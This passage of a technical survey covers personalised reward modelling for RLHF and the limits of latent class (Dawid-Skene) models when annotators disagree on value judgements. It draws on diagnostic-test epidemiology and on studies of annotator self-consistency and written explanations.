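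Language models trained to maximise the worst-off group's reward won between 54.5% and 60% of comparisons with the original model, depending on the group and the pair of preferences. Models trained on a single reward learned from equal numbers of each group won 52% to 56%. With only 50 test prompts, differences of this size could be due to chance. When one group was ten times as large as the other, the model trained on a single reward won only about 45% of comparisons for the minority, so training left them worse off. *MPO* (2025) adds that MaxMin-RLHF takes a lot of computation, because it trains several reward models, and that balancing competing objectives makes its training unstable.

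### A reward model for each person

People rarely fall into two tidy camps. *PAL* (2024) allows for mixtures by giving each person an ideal point, the location of their perfect response in a space where similar responses lie close together. People tend to prefer whichever response is closer to their ideal point. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, political scientists have long used such models to represent voters. In PAL, each ideal point is a weighted average of a few prototypes $p_1, \dots, p_K$ that everyone shares:

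$$a_u = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{uk}\,p_k$$

The weights for person $u$ are never negative and add up to one. With five prototypes, a new user therefore adds only four unknown numbers, and a few comparisons may be enough to estimate them.

Variational preference learning doesn't even need to estimate weights for a new user. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, train a second network, the encoder, to read a few of a person's labelled comparisons, $C$, and produce a probability distribution $q(z \mid C)$ over a hidden vector $z$ that describes their taste. The reward model receives $z$ along with the prompt and response. Training maximises

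$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid C)}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(y^+,z)-r(y^-,z)\big)\right] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid C)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term is higher when the model predicts the person's other choices well. The second penalizes the encoder for departing from a shared starting distribution $p(z)$, so the encoder should describe a person in detail only if the detail improves predictions. After training, a new user answers between two and eight survey questions, and the encoder infers a description of them from the answers. In simulated robot tasks, choosing the most informative questions achieved the same performance with half as many questions.

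Poddar and colleagues report large gains over the Bradley-Terry model, again with simulated users. In one test, half the users always preferred the more helpful response and half the more honest one. With Llama 2, accuracy rose from 47% to 76%. But the researchers had removed the comparisons on which all users agreed, so a model without information about the user could hardly do better than chance. With four kinds of user and the smaller GPT-2, accuracy rose from 53% to 61%.

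### Planted and real differences

Simulated users have stable and opposing preferences because researchers gave them such preferences. To find out whether real people's choices show the same structure, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, separated what people share from what is particular to each. Their reward for user $u$ is

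$$r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)^{\top} V(\bar{w} + \delta_u)$$

Here $e(x,y)$ is the vector an existing reward model uses to represent a prompt and response, and $V$ contains a few directions in that vector space. The weights $\bar{w}$ on those directions are the same for all users, and $\delta_u$ adjusts them for user $u$. Setting every $\delta_u$ to zero gives everyone the same reward model, so the resulting change in accuracy shows how much the individual adjustments contribute.

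The personal part, $\delta_u$, contributed nothing measurable. The researchers tested it on PRISM, with 1,029 people, and on a sample of 200 people from Community Alignment, who had a median of 225 comparisons each. On Community Alignment, removing the personal part changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and people with more than 200 comparisons gained no more from it than the rest. For new users, learning $\delta_u$ from five comparisons made predictions 1.2 points worse than using the shared weights alone, and even fifty comparisons brought no improvement. The shared weights did improve on the original reward model, by three points.

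The method can find differences when they are large. Eldagla and colleagues created 60 artificial users with conflicting tastes, and in one test the personal rewards predicted their choices with 91% accuracy, compared with 52% for a single shared reward. When they planted two opposing preferences in the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. Strong, consistent differences would therefore probably have shown up. The method might miss weaker differences, or tastes that the underlying reward model doesn't represent in a simple way, such as wanting brief answers about facts and long ones about personal problems.

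Eldagla and colleagues also found a flaw in earlier evidence for personalised rewards. LoRe, a 2025 method, gives each user a weighted mix of shared rewards, much as PAL does with prototypes. Its published code stored each chosen response as plain text but each rejected one as a list, so rejected responses reached the model with brackets and quotation marks around them. A model could therefore identify the chosen response from the punctuation. After the researchers corrected the formatting, accuracy on held-out comparisons fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the reward model LoRe had started from.

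New benchmarks may not settle the matter either. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a language model wrote the pairs of responses, and the winner in each pair is the response that follows a specific user's criteria. This tests whether a reward model can apply known preferences, which is easier than inferring them from a person's votes.

Eldagla and colleagues' result is compatible with the success of annotator models in LeWiDi. Those models learned, among other things, how each person uses a scale, as with the annotator who favoured zero. Knowing such habits can improve predictions of people's ratings without changing the predicted choices, as in Raj's experiment on PRISM. Developers who train reward models on comparisons may therefore gain less from annotator identities than the results on ratings suggest.

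## Where latent class assumptions fail for value judgements

In the melioidosis study, each patient either had the infection or did not, whatever the tests showed. There may be no such fact about which answer to a question on disciplining a pet is better. If a developer fits the Dawid-Skene model to votes on that question, the model will still estimate a "true" answer and count votes for the other answer as errors when it calculates annotators' error rates.

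The model depends on six assumptions, and value-laden judgements can break every one of them.

| Assumption | How value-laden judgements can break it |
|---|---|
| Each comparison has one true answer | Groups apply different standards, or annotators have no preference |
| Errors are unrelated once the true answer is given | People who share a standard dissent together |
| An annotator's error rates are the same for every comparison | Someone agrees with colleagues about arithmetic but not about animals |
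| Error rates are the same in every population of comparisons | A rating from divisive prompts carries over to factual ones |
| Annotators do better than chance | A minority dissents on most of the comparisons it sees |
| Each annotator has labelled enough comparisons | Members of a small group rarely judge the same comparison |

### Two blocs and one truth

Suppose five annotators judge 100 comparisons. Three share one standard, two share another, and everyone applies their standard without error. The standards agree on 60 comparisons, where the votes are unanimous, and conflict on the other 40, where the votes split three to two.

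Gao and Zhou (2013), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, analyse a simple version of the Dawid-Skene model that suits this example. Each annotator has a single accuracy, used as both sensitivity and specificity, and the two answers are equally likely to be true before any votes are seen. The likelihood of the votes on one comparison is therefore the average of their probability if A is better and their probability if B is better.

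The EM algorithm usually starts from the majority vote, which matches the larger bloc's answer on all 40 contested comparisons. The three members of that bloc therefore get an accuracy of 100% and the other two get 60%. An annotator with 100% accuracy cannot be wrong, so in the next step the larger bloc's answer has a probability of 100% on every contested comparison, and the estimates stop changing. Gao and Zhou keep accuracies slightly away from 0 and 1, because the algorithm can get stuck at those values. Even with a cap of 99%, the odds in favour of the larger bloc would be more than 430,000 to 1.

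The larger bloc wins because the likelihood is highest when the model treats the fewest people as often wrong, not because of the starting point. If the larger bloc is right, the two others have an accuracy of 60%, so a unanimous vote has a likelihood of $\frac{1}{2}\times 0.6^2$, or 0.18, and a split vote has a likelihood of $\frac{1}{2}\times 0.4^2$, or 0.08. If the smaller bloc is right, the three others have an accuracy of 60%, and the likelihoods fall to $\frac{1}{2}\times 0.6^3$ and $\frac{1}{2}\times 0.4^3$, or 0.108 and 0.032. Over the 100 comparisons, each person treated as often wrong multiplies the likelihood by $0.6^{60}\times 0.4^{40}$, which is about $6\times 10^{-30}$.

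Suppose two more people who share the smaller bloc's standard judge the same comparisons, so that bloc has four members and the other has three. The model then rates the four at 100% and the three at 60%. It reverses all 40 labels with the same certainty as before, though nobody has changed their mind. A majority vote would also reverse the labels, but it would not lower anyone's rating or attach any certainty to the new labels.

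Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, simulated a less tidy version with 150 annotators, 80% in one group and 20% in another. Each of the 500 items received five labels, and annotators answered at random up to 25% of the time on average. The researchers tested majority voting, the Dawid-Skene model and three related models. As the share of divisive items rose, all five methods stayed accurate about the larger group's answers but became less accurate about the smaller group's. Some loss is inevitable when a method gives one answer per item, but the estimates of individual annotators also got worse. MACE, one of these models, estimates how often each annotator answers without trying. Its estimates had an average correlation of 0.58 with the annotators' true competence, compared with 0.81 for a model that allows each group its own true answer. Ivey and colleagues warn that a developer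 could mistake systematic disagreement among good annotators for poor work.

A comparison may also have no true answer for anyone. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* describes a spectrum from stable preferences, through weak or context-dependent ones, to responses with no preference behind them. The two-category model has no category for comparisons where annotators have no preference, so it assigns those a winner too.

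### When dissent counts as agreement

If the blocs conflicted on 80 comparisons instead of 40, the smaller bloc's estimated accuracy would be 20%. The optimal weight for its members' votes would then be $\log\frac{0.2}{0.8}$, or −1.39, so their votes for B would be evidence for A.

Counting an annotator's label as evidence against that label makes sense when the annotator is reliably wrong. In Gao and Zhou's analysis, an annotator with 20% accuracy is as useful as one with 80%. *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (2026) applies the same rule to councils of language models that contain persistent adversaries, so an adversary's endorsement of an answer lowers the estimated probability of that answer.

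The rule has perverse results for a sincere minority. Suppose three annotators have an estimated accuracy of 80% and choose A, and two others have an estimated accuracy of 20%.

| What the other two do | Odds that A is better |
|---|---|
| Vote for A | 4 to 1 |
| Do not vote | 64 to 1 |
| Vote for B | 1,024 to 1 |

When the two dissenters vote against A, the model assigns A a higher probability. They could lower that probability only by voting for A, the response they think is worse.

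As with medical tests, the model has a mirror-image solution that fits the data equally well with the labels reversed. Gao and Zhou rule it out by assuming that annotators' average accuracy is above one half. For value-laden judgements, this means assuming that the standard with more votes is the correct one.

### Errors that people share

The model that assumes independent errors fits the two-bloc votes badly. The two members of the smaller bloc always vote together, but if each erred independently 40% of the time, exactly one of them would dissent on about 48 of the 100 comparisons.

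Epidemiologists have the same problem with tests that work in similar ways, and one solution is to add a covariance term. In the notation of Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies*, the chance of results $x_i$ and $x_j$ on two tests, given the true condition $y$, is

$$P(x_i, x_j \mid y) = P(x_i\mid y)\,P(x_j\mid y) + (-1)^{x_i-x_j}\,\mathrm{cov}(X_i,X_j\mid y)$$

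A positive covariance makes matching results more likely. If the larger bloc is right and errors are unrelated, the other two would both be right 36% of the time, both wrong 16% and divided 48%. A covariance of 0.24 changes these figures to 60%, 40% and zero, which match the votes exactly.

But the larger bloc then loses its advantage. The table shows the natural log of the likelihood of all 100 comparisons, and values closer to zero mean a better fit.

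| Explanation | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| The larger bloc is right, and the other two make unrelated errors | −203.9 |
| The smaller bloc is right, and the other three make unrelated errors | −271.2 |
| The larger bloc is right, and the other two always err together | −136.6 |
| The smaller bloc is right, and the other three always err together | −136.6 |
| Each bloc has its own standard, and nobody errs | −136.6 |

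If people can make the same mistake, three people being wrong is no less plausible than two being wrong. The last three explanations predict the same votes, so more votes of the same kind could never distinguish them. The first model produced a winner only because it assumed that errors were independent.

Albert and Dodd (2004) showed in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* that a wrong assumption about how diagnostic tests depend on each other can bias estimates of accuracy and prevalence. With only a few tests, likelihood comparisons and other checks may not reveal which assumption is wrong.

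For example, the original researchers' final model of the melioidosis data allowed the antibody tests to be correlated in infected patients, and estimated that culture detects about 60% of infections. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* (Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues, 2023) reanalysed the data with other assumptions. The estimate was 74% when the model allowed the antibody tests to be correlated only in uninfected patients, and 67% when it allowed correlation in both groups. The last model predicted the data best, but the other two did almost as well.

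Shared errors tend to make annotators look more accurate than they are. Suppose three annotators are each right 70% of the time and the two possible answers are equally common. If their errors are independent, each pair's answers have a covariance of 0.04, and the three-test formula correctly estimates everyone's accuracy at 70%. Suppose instead that annotators 1 and 2 make some of the same mistakes and are both wrong 15% of the time rather than 9%. Their covariance rises to 0.10, and the formula estimates their accuracy at 82%. Its estimate for annotator 3, who is just as accurate but errs independently, falls to 63%. Pepe and Janes, who derived the formula, write that the estimators "clearly have no basis" when conditional independence fails.

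Keddie and colleagues found a similar pattern in 1,000 simulated datasets, each with 500 people who took five tests. Four tests tended to miss the same infected people, while the fifth had unrelated errors. When the model ignored the connection between the four, its 95% interval for the fifth test's specificity contained the true value in only 8% of datasets, compared with 97% when the model allowed for it. By analogy, a model that ignores shared errors would give the least reliable estimates for annotators whose judgement is unlike anyone else's.

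Ignoring dependence can still be better than trusting one imperfect test. In the same simulations, treating the fifth test as perfect gave intervals for the other tests' specificity that never contained the true value. But researchers often don't check their assumptions. *Latent Class Models in Diagnostic Studies When There is No Reference Standard* (2014) reviewed 64 studies and found that most assumed two classes, with tests independent within each class. More than a quarter reported nothing that would let a reader check the model.

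Dependence can also be negative. Suppose a developer's guidelines match each bloc's preference on 20 of the 40 contested comparisons. Every annotator is then right 80% of the time, but members of opposite blocs are never wrong together, so their errors have a covariance of −0.04. Subtil and colleagues note that much of the medical literature addresses only positive dependence, although tests that detect different groups of patients can have negative dependence.

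### A latent class is not the truth

Even a model that fits well may measure something other than what the researchers intended. Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, discusses a survey of 954 University of Maryland graduates. Researchers asked them in three different ways whether they had ever received a D or F, and checked the answers against official records.

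| Question | Graduates with a D or F who did not report it | Latent class estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ever received a D or F? | 26.2% | 2.1% |
| Ever received an unsatisfactory or failing grade? | 59.0% | 45.1% |
| What was your worst grade? | 25.0% | 1.2% |

The model correctly identified the second question as the worst, but it greatly underestimated how often people failed to report a bad grade. Someone who forgets or hides a D on one question will probably do so again on the next. The hidden class therefore seems closer to "graduates who report a bad grade" than to "graduates who received one". In preference data, the hidden class might similarly reflect a shared taste for long or polished responses, even if the developer wanted to measure accuracy.

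Spencer, building on a 1988 result by Uebersax, explains why latent class models usually underestimate error rates. Suppose test results depend on the true condition only through the hidden class. Some people without the condition will belong to the positive class, where positive results are more common, so the true false positive rate will be higher than the model's estimate. The same argument applies to false negatives. In a study of three hearing tests, the false positive rates measured against a reference standard were between 36% and 54%, but the latent class model's estimates were between 13% and 31%.

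### Error rates that change with the question

In the two-bloc example, the smaller bloc's accuracy of 60% is an average over two kinds of comparison and describes its members' performance on neither. By the larger bloc's standard, the smaller bloc's members are right on all 60 uncontested comparisons and wrong on all 40 contested ones. A member who judged only uncontested comparisons would have an accuracy of 100%, and one who judged only contested comparisons would have an accuracy of 0%, although their judgement is identical.

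RGPO, a method based on Dawid-Skene for preference data, gives each annotator one confusion matrix for all comparisons. Its category for ties can absorb some close calls, but nothing else in the model distinguishes an annotator with difficult comparisons from one with easy ones. This casts doubt on Huang and colleagues' claim that RGPO's reliability scores account for the difficulty of comparisons because it estimates them together with the true preferences.

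Item response models, which come from educational testing, do represent difficulty. Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, treat annotation as an exam without an answer key. In the simplest version, the chance that annotator $j$ labels item $i$ correctly is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(\theta_j - \beta_i)$$

where $\theta_j$ is the annotator's ability and $\beta_i$ is the item's difficulty. The researchers tested such models on six datasets with known answers. On most of them, the estimated abilities and difficulties closely matched those they obtained with the answer key. The models also inferred labels more consistently than most alternatives, though they were not the best on every dataset.

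Difficulty is a poor description of the contested comparisons, since more ability would not settle which standard to apply. Yet the model can reproduce the two-bloc votes almost perfectly by giving the 40 contested comparisons a difficulty between the abilities of the two blocs. It can treat either bloc as the more able one and the other as failing the hard questions. Wullschleger and colleagues start their algorithm from the majority vote, which would favour treating the larger bloc as more able.

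Ratings can also mislead when a developer applies them to a new population of comparisons. Suppose the five annotators go on to judge arithmetic, where each is right 90% of the time. An ordinary majority vote would be wrong on 0.9% of these comparisons. If the developer keeps the ratings from the first 100 comparisons, capped at 99%, each member of the larger bloc has a weight of 4.60 and each member of the smaller bloc 0.41. The larger bloc then decides every comparison by itself, so the earlier disagreement about values raises the error rate on factual labels to 2.8%.

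The Hui-Walter design, which compares two tests in two populations, relies on a similar assumption. Spencer describes how it was used to estimate how often judges and juries reach the wrong verdict, with burglary and car theft as the two populations. The analysis covered 411 trials and assumed that judges and juries were each as accurate for one crime as for the other. It estimated that judges would convict 0% of innocent defendants, with a standard error of 40 percentage points. Spencer doubts that the error rates were constant, because cases differ in difficulty and in the strength of the evidence.

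Estimating an annotator's accuracy also takes many labels. An annotator who is right 70% of the time has a 5% chance of getting four or fewer of ten comparisons right, which would give their votes a negative weight. The chance is 17% for an annotator who is right 60% of the time. These figures assume that the developer knows the true answers, so estimates from votes alone are even less reliable.

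Gao and Zhou prove that their version of the algorithm makes few labelling errors, but the proof requires every annotator to label every item and the number of items to exceed the square of the number of annotators. MultiPref meets neither condition. It has 227 annotators, whose square is 51,529, but only about 10,000 comparisons with four votes each. The algorithm may still work on smaller datasets, since these conditions are sufficient rather than necessary. The proof also requires one answer to be more common than the other, because the method for choosing a starting point fails when they are equally common. If a developer shuffles the order of responses, A and B are equally likely to be the better one.

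### Repairs

Epidemiologists have several ways to relax the independence assumption. A random effect represents a hidden trait of each patient, such as the severity of the disease, that influences several tests at once. In the version that Keddie and colleagues use, the sensitivity of test $j$ for patient $i$ is

$$\mathrm{Se}_{ij} = \sigma(\alpha_j + \beta_j s_i)$$

where $s_i$ is the hidden trait and $\beta_j$ measures how strongly it affects the test. Keddie and colleagues recommend allowing for dependence even when researchers are unsure that it exists. When errors were in fact unrelated, allowing for dependence in infected people cost less than 2% in efficiency. Their most general model was less dependable and had convergence problems in 3% to 13% of simulations.

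For annotators, $s_i$ would be a trait of the comparison. Keddie and colleagues use the same $\beta$ for all their antibody tests, so a patient who is hard for one test to classify is hard for the others too. A shared $\beta$ for annotators would describe comparisons that are difficult for everyone. Two opposed blocs would require $\beta_j$ to be positive for some annotators and negative for others. The model could then fit the votes well, but it would still not show which bloc was right.

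Another approach adds a separate covariance for each pair of tests in each class. *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* notes that such models need constraints to keep probabilities between zero and one. The number of unknowns also grows quickly. Five tests in one population give 31 independent frequencies and 11 unknowns. Covariances for the ten pairs in each of the two classes add 20 more unknowns, so no frequencies are left to check the model. With four tests, there are 21 unknowns, including the covariances, and only 15 frequencies. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, warn that the data may then not determine a unique estimate. For MultiPref's 227 annotators and two possible answers, this approach would require 51,302 covariances, more than the dataset's roughly 40,000 votes.

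Researchers can reduce the number of unknowns if they know in advance which tests are likely to share errors. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* recommends basing the dependence structure on knowledge of how the tests work, if possible. To do the same with annotators, a developer would need to know which of them share a standard.

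The most effective repair is to verify the true status of some cases. Koukounari, Jamil and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Class Analysis*, simulated tests for schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, with and without a reference standard for part of the sample. In the hardest setting, 250 people took five tests, 8% were infected, and a hidden trait affected every test. Without any verified cases, the average error in the estimated sensitivities ranged from −40 to +20 percentage points, and different models sometimes gave similar estimates that were far from the truth. Verifying 20% of cases reduced the error to at most about 10 points, and choosing the wrong model mattered much less than having no verified cases.

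That repair is unavailable if no comparison has a verifiable answer. Testing the annotators on arithmetic would show how well they do arithmetic, but not whose views about animals are correct. A developer can create a substitute by writing guidelines and asking experts to apply them to a sample of comparisons. The estimated accuracies then measure how well each annotator applies the developer's standard, but not whether that standard is right.

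Random effects and covariances are still useful without verified cases, although they describe the disagreement without resolving it. They let the model give less weight to three people who share a standard than to three who judge independently, so its estimates are less likely to be near certain.

Ivey and colleagues' NUTMEG goes further by replacing the single truth per item with a separate true answer for each group of annotators. It assumes that group members always give their group's answer when they are trying. In the two-bloc example, it would rate all five annotators at 100%, provided the developer had recorded each annotator's bloc. It needs no verified answers because it estimates only what each group thinks.

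NUTMEG needs enough members of each group to label the same item. In simulations, five labels per item were enough to recover the smaller group's answers with 92% accuracy when that group made up 30% of annotators. When it made up 10%, NUTMEG would have needed more than 15 labels per item to match that accuracy. MultiPref has four votes per comparison, so two or more members of a 10% group would judge the same comparison only about 5% of the time.

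The groups also have to match the real divisions in people's judgements. Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on real data, grouping people by gender, age, race or education. Models trained on its labels predicted each group's judgements of politeness better than models trained on the alternatives, but there was no significant difference for offensiveness. The researchers suggest that views of offensiveness varied for reasons unrelated to the groups.

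### The latent preference as a summary

Defenders of latent class models can reply that the hidden category does not have to be a fact about the world. Huang and colleagues write that their latent preference is "not intended to force a single objectively correct answer", and describe it as a statistical estimator that combines conflicting annotations into one coherent signal. This is reasonable, because a developer who needs one label per comparison has to summarise the votes somehow, and a summary can be useful even if it matches nobody's view exactly.

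But RGPO also uses the hidden category to score annotators. If the category is only a summary, a low score means that an annotator often differs from the summary, which is no reason to give their vote less weight. RGPO does so anyway, and Huang and colleagues justify this by saying that some annotators have more expertise while others give noisy or adversarial labels. That justification assumes there is a correct answer for the experts to know. Treating the category as a summary therefore justifies the inferred labels better than the reliability scores.

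The summary is also misleading in the two-bloc example, because it gives the larger bloc's answer a probability of 100% on comparisons where 40% of annotators disagree. Vote shares would describe the annotators more accurately and need no assumptions about their errors.

The model's assumptions are more reasonable when annotators are trying to report the same fact, such as whether the sieve of Eratosthenes solves a number theory problem or whether a response stays under 50 words as instructed. Some annotators will check carefully and others will not, and the model was designed to estimate that kind of difference.

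The Dawid-Skene model can then do much better than a majority vote. Suppose three careful annotators are each right 90% of the time and six others guess at random. A majority of the nine is right 82% of the time. If the model learns to ignore the guessers, its labels are right 97% of the time. Gao and Zhou prove more generally that when most of a crowd is guessing, majority voting can keep making errors however many people vote, while the model's error rate falls exponentially. They also find that the model is more sensitive than majority voting to wrong assumptions.

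Inattentive annotators fit the model only if their errors are unrelated. If all six guessers instead always chose the longer response, they would form a bloc and outvote the three careful annotators.

A developer whose dataset mixes factual questions with value judgements could fit the latent class model only to the factual comparisons. Someone who guesses on arithmetic is probably not reading the other prompts either, so very low accuracy on the factual comparisons is a reason to distrust all of that person's labels. High accuracy shows that the person is careful, but it is not a reason to give their opinion about disciplining a pet more weight than anyone else's.

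## Telling mistakes from settled differences

The best way to treat disagreement depends on how much of it is error. For the necklace pair, the majority label is right and the soft label misleading if every dissenting vote is a slip, but the majority label hides a real minority if every dissent is sincere. One vote per person cannot distinguish slips from sincere dissent, but a second vote from the same people can help. Suppose everyone prefers the short response, but each annotator picks the wrong one a quarter of the time. If the developer repeats the question weeks later, 37.5% of annotators will change their answer. If instead a quarter of annotators sincerely prefer the long response and nobody slips, no one will change their answer.

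Asking annotators to repeat a comparison exposes only the mistakes they don't make again. An annotator who wrongly believes that the sieve of Eratosthenes solves the number theory problem will probably choose the same response next month. To find such mistakes, the developer has to ask annotators for their reasons.

### How often people contradict themselves

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of them came up twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled. The results cover 404 people who passed all the attention checks and completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks.

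On average, people departed from their usual answer to a repeated comparison, meaning the one they gave more often, between 6% and 20% of the time. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the comparison involved more trade-offs. The 20% rate is higher than it looks, because someone who answered by tossing a coin six times would depart from their usual answer only 34% of the time on average.

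Keswani and colleagues found that some participants came to rely on fewer of the patients' features, while others changed their answers without a clear pattern. A person who changes an answer after thinking about it has not made a mistake, and the researchers ask whether a developer should then follow the earlier answer, the later one or neither.

Consistency also varies between tasks. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people identified techniques of social influence in texts and later labelled the same texts again. They agreed with themselves at 0.44 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, and with one another at about 0.32. Self-agreement limits how much of the disagreement can come from settled differences, because if people agreed with themselves no more than with others, there would be no sign of stable differences between them. The gap here is only 0.12, although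 the researchers point out that annotators who are learning ought to change some of their answers.

Annotators in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) rated pairs of AI responses on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again much later in reverse order, their ratings moved by an average of only 0.21 to 0.33 points. Yet ratings from different annotators correlated at only 0.45 to 0.69, so much of the disagreement probably reflected settled differences rather than mistakes.

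In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), by contrast, much of the disagreement disappeared when two annotators re-rated 250 texts for subjectivity. Their new ratings correlated more strongly with each other (0.68) than with their own earlier ones. Some of this convergence may be chance, because the sample included texts whose first ratings were far apart, and extreme differences tend to shrink when people repeat a measurement.

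When a person labels the same material twice, the changes can also follow a pattern. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label each segment's function, then do it again months later. The expert divided the texts in much the same places but labeled the segments differently, often with the same sequence of functions shifted one step earlier or later. This is only an illustration because it involves a single reader, but it shows why a model that treats every change as random noise may be wrong.

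### The disagreement deconvolution

Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, used repeated answers to estimate how people would vote without slips. They define an annotator's primary label as the one that person would give most often if asked the same question many times. Let $f$ be the chance that an answer differs from the primary label. On a yes-or-no question, two answers from the same person disagree when exactly one of them has flipped, so the rate of self-disagreement is

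$$r = 2f(1-f) \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad f = \frac{1-\sqrt{1-2r}}{2}$$

If a share $p$ of the votes went to an answer, the share of people whose primary label it is can then be estimated as

$$p^* = \frac{p-f}{1-2f}$$

This reverses the effect of slips on a soft label. For example, if annotators contradict themselves on 20% of repeated comparisons, $f$ is 11%, and a vote of 75 to 25 becomes 82 to 18. When $f$ is zero, the method leaves the soft label unchanged. When $f$ is larger than the minority's share of the vote, it returns the majority label.

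Few datasets contain repeated answers from every annotator to every question, so Gordon and colleagues pool items with similar levels of disagreement and estimate one flip rate for each pool. Their main example is a dataset of 1.8 million online comments judged for toxicity, with about 100,000 repeated judgements. In the pool where 55% to 60% of votes were for "toxic", annotators contradicted themselves 29% of the time, which gives a flip rate of 18%.

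A hypothetical classifier that always predicts the majority label is perfect by the usual standard, but it cannot match every annotator when they disagree.

| Task | Measure | Score against every vote | Score with slips removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | AUROC | 0.697 | 0.734 |
| Adult content | Accuracy | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Credibility of articles | Accuracy | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| Meaning of a word in context | Accuracy | 98.7% | 99.7% |
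| Photographs (CIFAR-10H) | Accuracy | 90.1% | 91.1% |

The score of a real toxicity classifier of the time fell from 0.97 to 0.73, a drop that *Jury Learning* cites from this work. Removing slips closed only 12% of the gap between the imaginary classifier's score and a perfect one for toxic comments, and only 2% for adult content. Under the method's assumptions, most of the disagreement on these two tasks was therefore stable.

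However, the repeated questions in such datasets often serve as attention checks, and annotators who remember their first answer will look more consistent than they are. Gordon and colleagues tested the method on 577 comments that at least one annotator had labelled three or more times, using that annotator's most common answer as the primary label. The correction brought the measured AUROC about 36% closer to the value calculated from those labels, but most of the gap remained.

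The other three tasks had no repeated questions, so the researchers trained a model to predict each person's labels from those of similar annotators and counted its errors as flips. This method is much less reliable. On adult content, where both methods were possible, it gave an average flip rate of 22.6%, compared with 5.4% from repeated questions. The model cannot predict a view that few others share, so the method counts some settled but unusual opinions as flips.

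### Asking for reasons

*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) combined repeated annotation with written reasons. In the first round, four annotators judged whether the second sentence in each of 500 pairs follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it or does neither (neutral). They could choose more than one label and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each, 1,933 in total. Leonardelli and colleagues later used the first-round data in LeWiDi-2025.

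At least a month later, the same four people saw all the explanations without names, including their own, and judged whether each made sense for its label, giving 7,732 judgements. Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if everyone who chose it rejected their own explanation. If at least one of them still accepted theirs, the label counts as legitimate, even if the other annotators disagreed.

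In one item, the first sentence says that the price of newspaper preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and the second says that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose entailment, but all four rejected that annotator's explanation in the second round. Two chose neutral because the text gives no maximum price, and everyone accepted that. The fourth chose contradiction because the text mentions cents rather than dollars. Two colleagues accepted this explanation, but its writer rejected it, so it counts as an error.

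The error rate depends on what one counts. Annotators did not confirm 221 of their 1,933 explanations (11.4%). Counting each different label once per item, 129 of 878 labels (14.7%) were errors. Removing them reduced the average number of labels per item from 1.76 to 1.50, so roughly a third of the labels beyond the first were mistakes. The items were chosen because earlier annotators had disagreed about them, and the figures cannot be applied directly to comparisons of AI responses.

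Unpopular labels were more likely to be errors, but most were still legitimate. When Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the labels by how few of the four annotators had chosen them, 42 of the top 100 were errors. A developer who discarded those 100 would lose 58 labels that at least one annotator still defended. Ranking by the votes of 100 crowdworkers instead put fewer errors in the top 100, at 35. Ranking by the other annotators' judgements of the explanations put slightly more there, at 47.

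Self-rejection also depends on how strict people are with themselves. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) models the chance that one annotator (the judge) accepts an explanation written by another (the writer). Of the variance attributed to four sources, judges account for 49%, items for 40%, pairings of writer and judge for 10% and writers for 1%. The annotators were about equally good at writing explanations that others would accept, but some were much harder to satisfy. A lenient annotator who made many mistakes would still have a low error rate under VariErr's rule.

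Chew and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is mostly stable variation between people. In support of this, annotators' odds of rejecting their own labels were about a third lower on ambiguous items. But annotators can differ in strictness without understanding the sentences differently. The pairings are better evidence of shared viewpoints, but they account for only a tenth of the variance. All these estimates are rough because there were only four annotators. Two people may also agree because they share a bad habit, such as relying on overlapping words.

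Annotators' reasons can also reveal disagreement that their labels hide. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) found that annotators gave the same label for different reasons in about 13% of a related dataset. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) found that annotators who gave the same type of reason usually chose the same label. For reward learning, a short explanation from an annotator could show whether they chose the long necklace response because they value detail or because they misread the prompt.

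### Differences between groups

Random slips should not depend on an annotator's age or gender. If two groups slip equally often and still vote differently on the same items, at least part of the difference is settled. Slips make the difference look smaller than it is. With a 10% slip rate, a true gap of 25 percentage points appears as 20. The DICES dataset, published in 2023, supports such comparisons because large panels of raters with recorded demographics judged the safety of the same chatbot conversations.

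Two groups can really differ even when most of the disagreement is within each group. Suppose two equally large groups judge a response, and 70% of one and 50% of the other call it safe. The gap is large enough to matter for policy, but it accounts for only 4% of the variance in individual votes. Knowing someone's group also wouldn't help to guess their vote, because guessing "safe" for everyone is right 60% of the time and no guess based on group does better.

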